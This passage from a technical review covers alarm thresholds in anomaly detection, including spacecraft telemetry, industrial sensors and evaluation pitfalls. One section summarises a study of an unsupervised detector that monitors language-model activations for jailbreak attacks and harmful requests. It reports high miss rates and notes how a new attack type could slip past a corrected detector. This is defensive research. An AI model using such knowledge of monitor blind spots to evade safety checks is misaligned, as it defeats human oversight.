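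Large batches need large calibration sets. With n calibration scores, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), and a single unusual reading in a batch of m raises an alarm only if its p-value is at most α/m. In the 100-channel plant, detecting a fault on one channel at an α of 10% requires at least 999 calibration scores if each minute is a batch, and about 43 million if a whole month of 4.32 million tests is one batch.

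Small batches create another problem because they often contain no fault. Every alarm in a fault-free batch is false, so the procedure can only limit how often such batches raise any alarm. With one-minute batches and an α of 10%, up to one healthy minute in ten may do so. In a month of 43,200 minutes with one real fault, about 4,320 minutes could have false alarms. Nearly all the alarms would then be false, even though the false discovery rate in each batch was within its limit. The procedure is therefore better suited to data whose batches usually contain some faults, such as card payments grouped by week, than to readings from a machine that fails once a year.

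Even in a suitable batch, the actual share of false alarms can be well above the average. The guarantee also no longer holds if an analyst sees too few alarms at 5% and tries again at 10%. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) addresses both problems with a bound that holds at every threshold simultaneously. The p-values of normal readings depend only on how the scores rank, so a computer can simulate them with random numbers, without any information about the machine. Repeating the simulation shows how many normal readings could plausibly have p-values below each threshold. If at most 20 could plausibly have p-values below 0.01 and the batch has 50 alarms at that level, the bound on the share of false alarms is 40%.

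The bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 simulated trials, above the guaranteed 90%. Each trial used 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test examples, a tenth of them anomalies. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be too cautious at any single threshold. It is most useful to an analyst who wants to look at the alarms before deciding how many to investigate.

### Two thresholds for a solar power plant

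A threshold can also limit other kinds of error if the operator has labels. *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) uses two thresholds to classify infrared images of solar receivers. The system accepts images that score below the lower threshold as normal, flags those above the upper one as anomalous, and sends the rest to an expert.

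The operator chooses a risk, such as the false positive rate, and a limit for it. The method uses a calibration set to test statistically whether each of many pairs of thresholds keeps the risk below the limit. Testing more pairs makes it more likely that one that exceeds the limit passes by luck, so the test becomes stricter as the number of pairs grows. With 50 possible values for each threshold, there are 1,275 pairs. The study set a 10% limit with 90% confidence. At those settings, a pair with no false alarms would need 22 normal images to pass if it were the only pair tested, but 90 if all 1,275 were tested. From the pairs that pass, the method chooses the one with the lowest sum of the false positive rate, the miss rate and the share of images sent to experts. If no pair passes, it sends every image to an expert.

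Normal images are enough to test the false positive rate, but choosing the best pair of thresholds or limiting a risk such as a poor F1 score requires labelled anomalies. Estievenart and colleagues had a small labelled set of normal and anomalous images. They report that the false positive rate stayed within its limit during five months of data from one plant and six from another, and that the system sent few images to experts. However, the guarantee requires scores that are independent of the calibration set, and theirs were not entirely independent because they used the same labelled images to decide when to stop training and to calibrate the thresholds.

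### What the calibration set has to represent

All these guarantees assume that future normal data resemble the calibration data. The bearing whose false positive rate rose from 1% to 37% in warm weather could have had a valid tolerance limit in winter. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) acknowledges that seasonal changes violate this assumption for its sensors and treats the conformal guarantee as an ideal. Its method adjusts the threshold as data arrive, but *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that thresholds that follow slow changes can also adapt to slow faults and miss them.

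Even if nothing changes, the limit applies only to normal data as a whole. If restarts make up 1% of a pump's normal readings and score higher than all the others, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate may flag every restart and no other normal reading, and still meet the guarantee. *Towards Universal Representation-Based Process Control* (2026) found a milder version of this problem with windows of different lengths. Calibrating them together gave some lengths too many false alarms and others too few, and a separate calibration for each length restored the intended rate for all of them. However, each separate limit needs its own data. A pump with ten operating modes would need 299 independent examples of each to support a 1% limit in every mode, and some modes may occur only a few times a year.

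### Why the guarantees do not limit missed faults

Methods that use only normal data do not limit the number of missed faults. A detector that gave every reading a random score would satisfy the conformal guarantee, but at a false positive rate of 1% it would detect only 1% of faults. The worst combination in Deng's tests had a valid threshold, yet it flagged only 8.9% of images with point defects, compared with 4.8% of normal images.

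A limit on missed faults requires examples of faults. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models* limits both false alarms and missed failures by testing each threshold on labelled successes and failures, and selects no threshold if none passes both tests. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) limits the miss rate instead of the false positive rate. This is possible because pictures of fires are easy to collect, but the limit applies only to fires like those in the pictures.

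*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026), a study of unsafe behaviour by large language models, states that controlling false positives alone does not bound the rate of missed unsafe inputs. Its detector learns only from safe examples, about 206,000 per model, because attackers keep inventing new methods.

The detector uses the language model's internal activations, typically about 4,000 numbers, from the end of the model's response. A sparse autoencoder converts them into about 16,000 features, of which only about 100 are active for any one input. The detector sorts the safe examples into clusters and keeps only the features that are most often active. Its anomaly score is the distance from a new input to the centre of the nearest cluster, measured on those features. Leaving out the other features makes irrelevant measurements less likely to hide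 an anomaly, and raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.90 for one model, GPT-oss 20B. A second version, LearnedMask, chooses features separately for each cluster and uses reconstruction error as the score.

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on requests for harmful content, hateful language and attacks designed to bypass a model's safeguards. The table gives the recall of both versions at a false positive rate of 5%, and the AUROC of the first version, FreqMask. The last column gives results for a simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples.

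| Language model | FreqMask AUROC | FreqMask recall | LearnedMask recall | Classifier recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 28.7% | 35.9% | 87.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 67.5% | 68.5% | 96.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.937 | 45.7% | 45.0% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 53.5% | 71.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 26.4% | 64.2% | 94.2% |

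FreqMask had its highest AUROC on LLaMA3 but missed more than half of the unsafe inputs there. The classifier did much better on every model, but the comparison favours it because it was trained on labelled unsafe examples and was not tested on an entirely new kind of attack.

Chen and colleagues computed these recall figures from labeled test data and did not calibrate a threshold separately. They prove that if an operator calibrated one on m independent safe examples, the false positive rate would, with 95% confidence, exceed its target by at most √(1.84/m), or 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 examples. This bound is much looser than the tolerance limit because it covers every possible threshold at once. It would take more than 18,000 examples to support a limit of 1%, compared with 299 for the tolerance limit.

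Neither bound would help with new kinds of harmless text. Chen and colleagues added two types that were missing from the training data, common-sense puzzles and ordinary conversations with a helpful assistant. FreqMask's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across the six models, and on three of them it was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The false positive rate on the new harmless text ranged from 12% to 92%.

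They corrected this by adjusting the scores within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. FreqMask's AUROC then rose to at least 0.96 on every model, and the false positive rate on the new text fell to 4.1% or less. The correction works because unsafe inputs gather in a few clusters and the new harmless ones in others. An attack of a kind missing from the labels might fall into a cluster whose scores the correction lowered, making the detector more likely to miss it.

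## Filtering alarms and adjusting thresholds over time

With a fixed threshold, an alarm depends only on the current score. An operator who has monitored a machine for months also knows how the scores changed in the last hour, which channels have raised false alarms before and which commands the machine has received. Engineers use this information to write rules that cancel alarms and that move the threshold when normal operation changes. These rules can remove many more false alarms than real ones, but each can also hide a fault. The most detailed evidence comes from spacecraft telemetry.

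### How Telemanom raises an alarm

*Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) introduced Telemanom, a detector that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed for the soil-moisture satellite SMAP and the Mars rover Curiosity. Telemanom became the most widely used deep detector for spacecraft telemetry.

Telemanom has a separate network for each channel, so engineers can see where an alarm came from. Each network is an LSTM, a type that carries information forward from earlier inputs, and it predicts the channel's next value from the last 250 values and a record of commands to the spacecraft. Networks rarely predict abrupt changes perfectly, so even a normal jump can cause a spike in the prediction error. To dampen these spikes, Telemanom replaces each error with a weighted average of the current and earlier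 errors, giving recent errors the most weight.

The threshold comes from the last 2,100 smoothed errors, or about 35 hours of one-minute values. Telemanom tries thresholds between 2.5 and 10 standard deviations above their mean. For each one, it removes all the errors above the threshold and calculates how much the mean μ and the standard deviation σ fall as a result. It then chooses the threshold with the highest value of

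(Δμ/μ + Δσ/σ) / (n + m²),

where Δμ and Δσ are the two reductions, n is the number of errors removed and m is the number of unbroken runs they form. Suppose one threshold removes a single run of 20 errors, which lowers the mean by 10% and the standard deviation by 40%. Its value is 0.5/(20 + 1), or 0.024. A lower threshold removes 40 errors in four runs and lowers the mean by 12% and the standard deviation by 45%. Its value is only 0.57/(40 + 16), or 0.010, so Telemanom chooses the higher threshold.

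This rule does not assume that errors follow a bell curve, and in Hundman and colleagues' data none of the sets of errors did. But it picks out whatever stands out in the recent data, even if nothing is wrong. For example, if 2,100 errors followed a bell curve, about 13 would lie more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Correia and colleagues add that the method is less automatic than its name suggests, because somebody has to choose the range of thresholds by experiment, which requires labelled data. If no error exceeds any of the thresholds, the formula is undefined.

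### Pruning alarms that barely stand out

Telemanom's last step, pruning, cancels alarms whose errors are only slightly higher than the noise around them. It lists the highest error in each flagged run, from largest to smallest, and adds the highest unflagged error. It then calculates the percentage drop from each value to the next and finds the last drop that reaches a set minimum. Telemanom keeps the alarms for runs above that drop and cancels the rest.

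In Hundman and colleagues' example, two flagged runs have peak errors of 0.01396 and 0.01072, and the highest unflagged error is 0.00994. The minimum drop from one value to the next is 10%. The drop from 0.01396 to 0.01072 is 23%, so the first run remains an alarm. The drop from 0.01072 to 0.00994 is only 7%, so Telemanom cancels the second alarm.

Whether a real fault survives pruning therefore depends on both the fault and the noise. If the highest unflagged error had been 0.0090, the drop from 0.01072 would have been 16% and both alarms would have remained. With a minimum drop of 10%, every surviving alarm must peak at least 11% above the highest unflagged error. Two equally large faults are both kept, even though there is no drop between them, because both lie above the large drop to the noise.

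The original test used 82 channels with 105 anomalies that engineers had identified from incident reports. The minimum drop was 13%. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Hundman and colleagues report.

| Spacecraft | Pruning | Precision | Recall | Real anomalies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP | no | 43.0% | 92.8% | 64 of 69 | 85 |
| SMAP | yes | 85.5% | 85.5% | 59 of 69 | 10 |
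| Curiosity | no | 75.8% | 69.4% | 25 of 36 | 8 |
| Curiosity | yes | 92.6% | 69.4% | 25 of 36 | 2 |
| Both | no | 48.9% | 84.8% | 89 of 105 | 93 |
| Both | yes | 87.5% | 80.0% | 84 of 105 | 12 |

How much a filter helps depends on the alarms it receives. Pruning removed 81 false alarms and five real detections, or about 16 false alarms for each detection lost. With a different threshold rule, which assumed that the errors followed a bell curve, it removed only 18 false alarms and lost nine real detections, or two false alarms for each detection lost.

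Daily use was harder than the test, which covered only a few days around each known anomaly, on channels that had one. The SMAP test data add up to about 300 days of a single channel, with 10 false alarms left after pruning. At that rate, 700 channels would produce more than 20 false alarms a day. SMAP's engineers began a trial of Telemanom on over 700 channels in October 2017, and it found several confirmed anomalies. Hundman and colleagues still called false alarms a major obstacle to its adoption, since investigating even a couple of them can discourage engineers from using it.

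### The European Space Agency's test

*European Space Agency Dataset and Benchmark for Real-World Anomaly Detection* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, preprint 2024, final version 2026) presents a benchmark based on missions that engineers chose because their anomalies were hard to detect with simple limits on sensor values. Detectors train on the first half of each mission and then search the second half without access to later data. Each half of Mission1 lasts seven years.

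The benchmark compares detectors on one quality at a time, in an order set by spacecraft engineers. The F0.5 score comes first and measures how well a detector avoids false alarms and finds events. The benchmark then compares how well detectors name the affected subsystems and channels, avoid repeated alarms, time the start of an event, and mark its full duration. Kotowski and colleagues tested eight algorithms, mostly with default settings. They adapted Telemanom to handle larger datasets, commands, and anomalies in the training data.

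The table gives results for Mission1, first on six channels that engineers often monitor and then on all 58 monitored channels. For comparison, it includes an autoencoder with thresholds of three and five standard deviations. Precision and recall are based on counts of events, and precision includes the benchmark's correction for time spent in alarm.

| Detector | Channels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
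| Telemanom without pruning | 6 | 0.148 | 0.894 |
| Telemanom with pruning | 6 | 0.999 | 0.424 |
| Autoencoder, threshold of 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.554 |
| Autoencoder, threshold of 5 | 6 | 0.063 | 0.338 |
| Telemanom without pruning | 58 | 0.007 | 0.946 |
| Telemanom with pruning | 58 | 0.050 | 0.870 |
| Autoencoder, threshold of 5 | 58 | 0.005 | 0.804 |

On six channels, pruning removed every false alarm. Mission1 has only 200 marked events, so a single false alarm would have kept precision below 0.996. Raising the autoencoder's threshold also eliminated a large share of its detections, but most of its remaining alarms were still false. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in other ways, but it suggests that filtering alarms by comparing them with their surroundings can achieve more than raising the threshold alone.

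The fall in recall from 0.894 to 0.424 is probably less serious than it looks, because the benchmark's main results count rare normal events as events to be found. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* also gives a result for anomalies alone, apparently on the same six channels, where the pruned detector had an F0.5 score of 0.968. Even with perfect precision, that score requires a recall of at least 0.86. Many of the lost detections were therefore probably rare normal events that an engineer would not have wanted to hear about.

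Pruning helped much less on all 58 channels. Precision fell from 0.999 on six channels to 0.050, which allows up to 19 false alarms for every correct one. Part of the drop came from having about ten times as many channels, because the benchmark counts a false alarm if any channel raises one. But that would not explain the whole drop. Kotowski and colleagues observe that channels influence each other, so a false detection on one often spreads to unrelated channels. Training on the extra channels also made the model worse. Even when tested only on the original six channels, Telemanom had much lower precision after training on all 58 than after training on those six. A filter tuned on a few channels may therefore fail on a whole spacecraft, which can have thousands.

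Pruning and smoothing also had side effects. On the six channels, pruning cut the share of affected channels that Telemanom identified from 74% to 28%, so an engineer would have had less idea where to look. Without pruning, 86% of its correct detections began before the marked start of the event, partly because smoothing spreads errors over time. Engineers told the benchmark's developers that they may dismiss an early alarm as false if they can't confirm it soon.

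On Mission2, where most events are rare but normal, pruning only raised precision on all channels from 0.052 to 0.058. Many of its events follow commands and cannot be forecast from earlier telemetry. Kotowski and colleagues concluded that none of the algorithms was ready for effective use in operations.

### Newer results on the same missions

A better forecaster recovered much of the recall lost to pruning. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey, 2026) combined Telemanom's threshold rule with a convolutional network, which detects short patterns in the data. On the same six Mission1 channels, this combination had a precision of 99.8% and a recall of 72.3%. A version small enough for a miniature satellite, using 59 kilobytes of working memory, had similar precision and a recall of 61.6%. Goetze and colleagues merged events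 less than a minute apart and accepted slightly early detections, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the benchmark's.

Spacecraft engineers tend to prefer a missed anomaly to a false alarm because the spacecraft's own automatic systems provide basic protection. Operators of a plant without such protection should not adopt the same preference.

Progress on all channels is harder to judge. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, published in September 2026, reports a precision of 0.852 and a recall of 0.408 on Mission1, and a precision of 0.721 and a recall of 0.621 on Mission2, without selecting channels or using labels. Its precision is far higher than pruned Telemanom's, but the test conditions differed. The method retrains its model every month and merges alarms less than six hours apart into one event, so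 a dozen false alarms in one evening count as one. It flagged 2.3% of normal time on Mission1, or about eight days a year, and 20% on Mission2, or more than ten weeks a year. An engineer could hardly investigate an alarm that was on for a fifth of the time, and some real events will fall within it by chance.

Additional channels are useful if a model can learn which parts of them matter. In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, an unsupervised method that adds up how extreme each channel's value is had a precision of 0.60 on the six channels but only 0.08 on all of them. When given all the channels, a network trained on labelled anomalies increased its recall from 1% to 63% at almost the same precision. Some of the study's figures are inconsistent with each other, so the exact values deserve little weight, but the unsupervised method's decline agrees with the benchmark.

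### Requiring an alarm to last

The simplest filter raises an alarm only after several consecutive readings exceed the threshold. If false exceedances were independent and occurred in 1% of readings, requiring three in a row would remove 99.99% of false episodes, meaning unbroken runs of false exceedances. In practice, false exceedances cluster. If each has a 90% chance of being followed by another, false episodes last ten readings on average and the rule removes only 19% of them. Removing 90% would require 23 readings in a row, and the detector would then miss any fault that lasted fewer than 23 readings.

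Twelve of Mission1's 196 anomalies and rare normal events last no more than three readings at the usual 30-second interval. A rule requiring four anomalous readings in a row would miss all of them unless smoothing had spread their high scores over more readings. The benchmark's preprint argues that short anomalies may matter even more than long ones, which engineers can more easily spot themselves.

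The rule also delays the alarm, especially for faint faults. Suppose a fault pushes each reading over the threshold with 70% probability, independently of the others. The first exceedance comes after an average of 1.4 readings, and the first run of three after 6.4. If the probability is 30%, the averages are 3.3 and 51. At one reading a minute, the run of three would take an average of 51 minutes, which could be far too long for a leaking fuel line.

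A low-pass filter is less strict. It smooths out rapid changes but does not require an unbroken run. Lira, Siqueira-Filho and Prudêncio, in *Decision Threshold Selection and Low-Pass Filter Application for Anomaly Detection*, tested one on data from the air production unit of a metro train in Porto, recorded between February and August 2020. Autoencoders scored each operating cycle of the unit. The filter's formula was

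new value = old value + α × (input − old value),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the filter responds. Lira and colleagues tried filtering the scores before applying the threshold, and filtering the resulting yes-or-no detections afterwards. Filtering the detections cut the false positive rate by a factor of up to 5.5, but it also reduced the number of real anomalies detected. They considered the filter essential for recognising sequences of anomalies, as opposed to isolated ones.

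The filter can miss intermittent faults. Suppose α is 0.2, a detection counts as 1 and its absence as 0, and the alarm sounds when the filtered value exceeds 0.5. Starting from 0, one isolated detection raises the value only to 0.2, and it takes four in a row to pass the threshold, at 0.59. A fault detected in three of every four cycles will still set off the alarm and keep it on, although it never produces four detections in a row. But a fault detected in every third cycle never raises the value above 0.41, so the alarm never sounds, however long the fault lasts.

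Filtering the scores before applying the threshold preserves information about how large they are. If normal scores are close to zero and the threshold is 5, a single score of 50 raises the filtered value to 10 and keeps it above the threshold for four cycles. A brief but severe fault would therefore still raise an alarm, but so would a single corrupted measurement, which filtering the alarms instead would have suppressed.

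### Commands, past alarms and a few labels

Engineers can also suppress alarms that have a harmless cause, for example by muting a channel for ten minutes after a commanded reset. The mute hides any fault that occurs in those ten minutes, including a reset that goes wrong. According to the benchmark's preprint, some anomalies consist of a missing or unusual reaction to a command.

Muting the detector after commands has to be limited to very few types of command. According to the dataset's anonymised timeline, Mission2 executed about one command a minute on average, so muting the detector for a few minutes after every command could switch it off for much of the mission. Giving the commands to the forecasting model is safer, because the error still rises when an expected response is missing, but the model needs enough examples. For Mission1, the benchmark's developers used 11 of the 698 types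 of command as inputs and generally left out those that occurred fewer than three times in the training data. Telemanom's original version recorded only which module a command concerned, not what the command was. Hundman and colleagues expected that missions whose operations were less routine would need more detail.

Engineers can use past false alarms to set a minimum severity for new alarms. Telemanom scores each alarm by subtracting the threshold from its highest error, then dividing by the sum of the errors' mean and standard deviation. On channels that raise alarms too often, engineers can set the minimum just above the scores of confirmed false alarms. Hundman and colleagues report that this was important for improving precision, especially for normal behaviour that recurs at long intervals. But one severe false alarm can raise the minimum enough to hide many faults. If a channel's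 false alarms scored 0.4, 0.6 and 2.5, a minimum just above 2.5 would suppress a later fault that scored 2. Leaving out the highest score and setting the minimum just above 0.6 would keep that fault visible, but the worst false alarm would occasionally recur.

Labelling only the alarms gives no information about faults that score below the threshold. This may be why the choice of cases mattered so much in a 2025 experiment by Correia and colleagues, in which a simulated expert labelled a few runs of a simulated car powertrain. Their method aligned the anomaly-score curves of different runs by stretching or compressing them in time, then compared them. It found the unlabelled run most similar to one already labelled, then chose the run that differed most from it for the expert to label.

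The table shows the F1 score after 28 days for different ways of choosing runs for the expert to label. The expert labelled one or ten runs in each of five rounds. Without labels, the score was 0.04, and the best possible threshold would have given 0.68.

| Runs the expert labelled | 1 per round | 10 per round | 10 per round, 30% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
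| Highest scores | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Scores closest to the threshold | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Most different curves | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between repetitions, which also explains why some scores improved when labels were wrong. The clearest result is that every method did better than using no labels, even when almost a third of the labels were wrong. With only five labels, choosing varied runs worked much better than choosing the runs with the highest scores, and a crew that investigates alarms is roughly doing the latter. A crew could therefore spend some of its time checking a few runs that raised no alarm and look different from each other.

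### Two votes out of three

Another way to reduce false alarms is to run several detectors and require a majority to agree. Suppose each of three detectors has a false positive rate of 1% and misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two raise a false alarm on the same normal reading is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%.

The chance that at least two miss the same fault is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

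| Rule | False positive rate | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 10% |
| Any of three | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 27% |

Raising an alarm only when at least two of three detectors flag a reading lowers both the false positive rate and the miss rate, which changing a threshold cannot do. But detectors trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the vote less effective. Suppose restarts make up 0.5% of normal readings and were missing from the training data, so all three detectors flag every restart. Their other false alarms are independent and bring each detector's false positive rate to 1%. The vote then has a false positive rate of about 0.51%, 17 times the rate if all their false alarms were independent. Similarly, if each detector misses 10% of faults, and half of those are faults that none of the three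 can detect, the vote misses 5.8% of faults instead of the 2.8% it would miss if the detectors' misses were independent.

Training the same network three times from different random starting points would not solve this, because the training data would still lack the restarts. Detectors that use different sensors, or records from different periods, are more likely to fail independently. An operator can partly check for independence without labelled faults by counting how often two detectors flag the same held-out normal reading. If each has a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, both will flag about one normal reading in 10,000. This check can't show whether they miss the same faults.

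Raising an alarm whenever any detector does has the opposite weakness, because false alarms from all the detectors accumulate. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* tested this rule on Mission1 with models trained on labelled anomalies. A model that examined short segments had an F0.5 score of 0.886 on the larger part of the hidden test data. Adding alarms from a model for longer segments raised the score slightly, to 0.900, but adding alarms from a model for the longest segments instead lowered it to 0.794. With a different final classifier, adding alarms from the model for longer segments lowered the score from 0.887 to 0.612.

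### Thresholds that absorb a slow fault

The filters described so far don't address permanent changes in normal operation. If a machine's scores rise because of the weather, an operator may want the threshold to rise with them, but a slowly growing fault also raises scores.

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1, and at the start of each month the software sets the threshold so that 1% of the previous month's scores exceed it. A bearing then begins to wear, raising the average score by 0.2 a month.

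| Months of wear | Readings above the original threshold | Readings above the monthly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| 6 | 13% | 1.7% |
| 12 | 53% | 1.7% |

After a year, more than half of the readings exceed the original threshold, but only 1.7% exceed the monthly one. The bearing wears only slightly from one month to the next, and the software never compares it with its condition a year earlier. The table would be the same if harmless warming, instead of wear, had raised the scores at the same pace.

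Limiting how fast the threshold can move helps keep sudden faults detectable. The method in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* calculates a new threshold every month but moves only 5% of the way towards it, and never changes the current threshold by more than 5%. If a fault suddenly tripled the scores, the threshold would stay far below them for months. The 5% cap is weak against a slow fault, because rises of 5% a month add up to 80% in a year and more than triple the threshold in two. Moving only 5% of the way limits the threshold more, because it takes more than a year to cover half the distance to a new level.

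Monthly retraining can undo that protection. The model learns only from the previous month, so it treats last month's wear as normal and the scores may hardly rise. The method removes extreme outliers before training, but wear that affects the whole month equally produces no such outliers. The paper reports only overall results, so it is unclear how many of the missed anomalies developed slowly. Telemanom carries a similar risk, since SMAP's engineers retrained its networks every three days.

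In the 2025 experiment by Correia and colleagues, the threshold rose too far for a different reason. The software reset the threshold to the highest score in an expanding set of unlabelled validation data, which contained faults. The F1 score was 0.16 after one day and after seven, then fell to 0.12, 0.06 and 0.04 in the following weeks, even though the model itself was improving. The experiment used simulated data with separate faulty runs rather than a single fault that worsened over time. Its rule was also unusually fragile, because one extreme score could determine the threshold. The experiment shows that unsupervised updating can fail badly, but not how often a more careful rule would come to treat a slowly worsening fault as normal.

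One precaution is to keep suspicious data out of the next update. Lira and colleagues recalculated their model and threshold as they moved forward through the data, each time training on three weeks and removing cycles that the detector had flagged in an additional validation week. This keeps the model from learning a sudden fault as normal. It doesn't work for a slow fault, because the detector never flags it. The precaution can also preserve false alarms, because if the detector flags a new but harmless operating mode, the software removes the examples from which the model could have learned it.

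Keeping the original model and threshold running alongside the updated ones is a more reliable safeguard, because engineers can then limit the total movement as well as the monthly step. In the bearing example, a limit of 1 standard deviation would prompt an inspection after five months, when the monthly threshold was still flagging only 1.7% of readings. A hot summer could also push the scores past this limit, so comparing them with scores from the same season a year earlier would avoid some needless inspections, if the bearing was healthy then.

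## How published test results understate false alarms

Operators usually have to choose a detector before it has raised any alarms on their machines, so they rely on published test results. A detector with excellent published scores can still overwhelm them with false alarms. Its developers may have used the test labels to choose the threshold, or reported a measure that barely depends on how the detector performs at false positive rates an operator could accept. In tests on time series, they may also have counted a whole fault as detected because of a single alarm.

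### Choosing the threshold with the test labels

Many researchers try a range of thresholds on the labelled test data and publish the result for the best one. Cools and colleagues name the image detectors PatchCore, CFlow-AD and DRAEM as examples. An operator can't do the same, because nobody has labels for future faults.

A factory may have labels for a few past defects, so Cools and colleagues tested how well a threshold chosen from a few labeled defects would work. They chose the threshold that worked best on 10% of the defective images in the MVTec AD test set, then applied it to the full test set. The detector missed 30 of 92 leather defects and 58 of 119 screw defects. When they used 30% of the defective images, it still missed 21 of the 119 screw defects.

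In a second experiment they left out whole types of defect. When they set the threshold for bottles without examples of contamination, the detector missed five defects. When they left out two related kinds of surface damage on tiles, it missed 28 of 30. It had made no such errors when the calibration data included both kinds, so the missed defects must have scored higher than the normal tiles. A threshold just above the normal scores would have caught them, but the defects used for calibration had made the threshold too high.

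These thresholds missed defects. With a threshold based only on normal training images, the detector Dinomaly flagged most flawless products as defective. The near-perfect scores calculated with the full test labels did not reveal either problem.

The labels can also be wrong. Cools and colleagues found MVTec AD images labelled "good" that show a loose thread in a carpet, a cracked hazelnut shell and misaligned zipper teeth. A correct alarm on one of these counts as a false alarm, so tuning the threshold to the labels can improve a detector's score by making it miss real defects.

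The usual defence of best-threshold scores is that they are for comparing models, not for predicting how the models will perform in use. Giving every model its best threshold prevents a badly chosen threshold from hiding a good anomaly score. *CRAFTIIF* (2026) uses the best possible F1 score to diagnose poor results. If the F1 score at the actual threshold is much lower, the threshold is the problem. If the best possible F1 score is itself low, no threshold will help. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) also uses labels to search for the best threshold, but describes the resulting F1 scores as examples of "what could be possible".

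That is a reasonable use of test labels, but a poor basis for choosing a detector. Dinomaly was slightly more accurate than Cools and colleagues' extension of it (98% against 97%) when thresholds were set with test labels, but far less accurate when they were set from normal images. Even if differences in calibration explain part of that gap, an operator would want to know how heavily Dinomaly's lead depended on labels.

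The defence also fails when researchers use the labels for more than setting the threshold. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) examined 12 detectors that look for anomalous graphs, meaning networks of linked items. Each model is saved several times during training, and using test labels to pick a saved version raised scores by an average of 8.1 points compared with using normal data. The gain varied between detectors, which changed their ranking, including the top three. The experiment involved graphs and saved versions rather than sensor data and thresholds, but it shows that giving every model the same unfair help doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

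### What AUROC and best F1 leave out

*Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* relies on AUROC mainly because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. But AUROC averages recall over false positive rates from 0 to 100%, and few operators could accept a rate above 1%. Recall at rates below 0.1% contributes at most 0.001 to the AUROC.

Suppose the scores of normal readings follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for each of two detectors. Detector A's scores for faults also follow a bell curve, with a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation. Detector B scores 84% of faults higher than practically any normal reading, but can't distinguish the other 16% from normal data. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.92.

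| False positive rate | Recall of detector A | Recall of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93% | 89% |
| 10% | 76% | 86% |
| 1% | 37% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 84% |

An AUROC of 0.92 doesn't show how many false alarms a detector will raise, or whether lowering its threshold would catch the faults it misses. To catch 84% of faults, detector A needs a false positive rate of about 16%, so it raises roughly 160 times as many false alarms as detector B does at 0.1%. But lowering detector B's threshold hardly helps it catch the faults it can't recognise, which might be the dangerous ones.

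The best F1 score is measured at a single threshold, but often one that no operator would use. If half of the test readings come from faults, detector A reaches its best F1 score, 0.84, at a false positive rate of 20%. On a channel with one reading a minute, that would mean 288 false-alarm readings a day. Detector B's best F1 score is 0.91, with almost no false alarms. The two scores are close because false alarms lower F1 only slightly when so many of the test readings come from faults.

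An operator also can't tell from a good ranking where to put the threshold. *Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision* (2026) tested a method called TCL at thresholds of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. On one dataset it raised no alarms at any of them. Its recall was therefore zero at thresholds an operator might plausibly have picked, although its scores might still have ranked the anomalies above the normal data.

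### Credit for a whole fault after one hit

Faults in time series often last for hundreds of readings, and an operator may need only one alarm to respond. A scoring rule called point adjustment therefore counts every reading in a fault as detected if at least one of them raises an alarm, but it still counts false alarms individually.

Suppose a recording has 10,000 readings, 500 of which belong to a single long fault, and a useless detector raises an alarm on a random 1% of readings. It will flag about 5 readings during the fault and 95 outside it. Without adjustment, its recall is 1%, its precision is 5% and its F1 score is 0.02. There is a 99.3% chance that at least one alarm falls within the fault, in which case point adjustment counts all 500 fault readings as detected. Recall then rises to 100%, precision to 84% (500/595) and the F1 score to 0.91. A crew would still have to investigate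 about 95 false alarms for one fault.

The random alarms are likely to hit the fault because it is long. If it lasted only five readings, they would hit it 5% of the time.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, showed that point adjustment can make random scores look like a leading detector's. They compared random scores with seven published deep detectors on five common datasets, using the best threshold for each. The table gives the F1 scores they reported.

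| Dataset | Random scores, unadjusted | Random scores, adjusted | Best published detector, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
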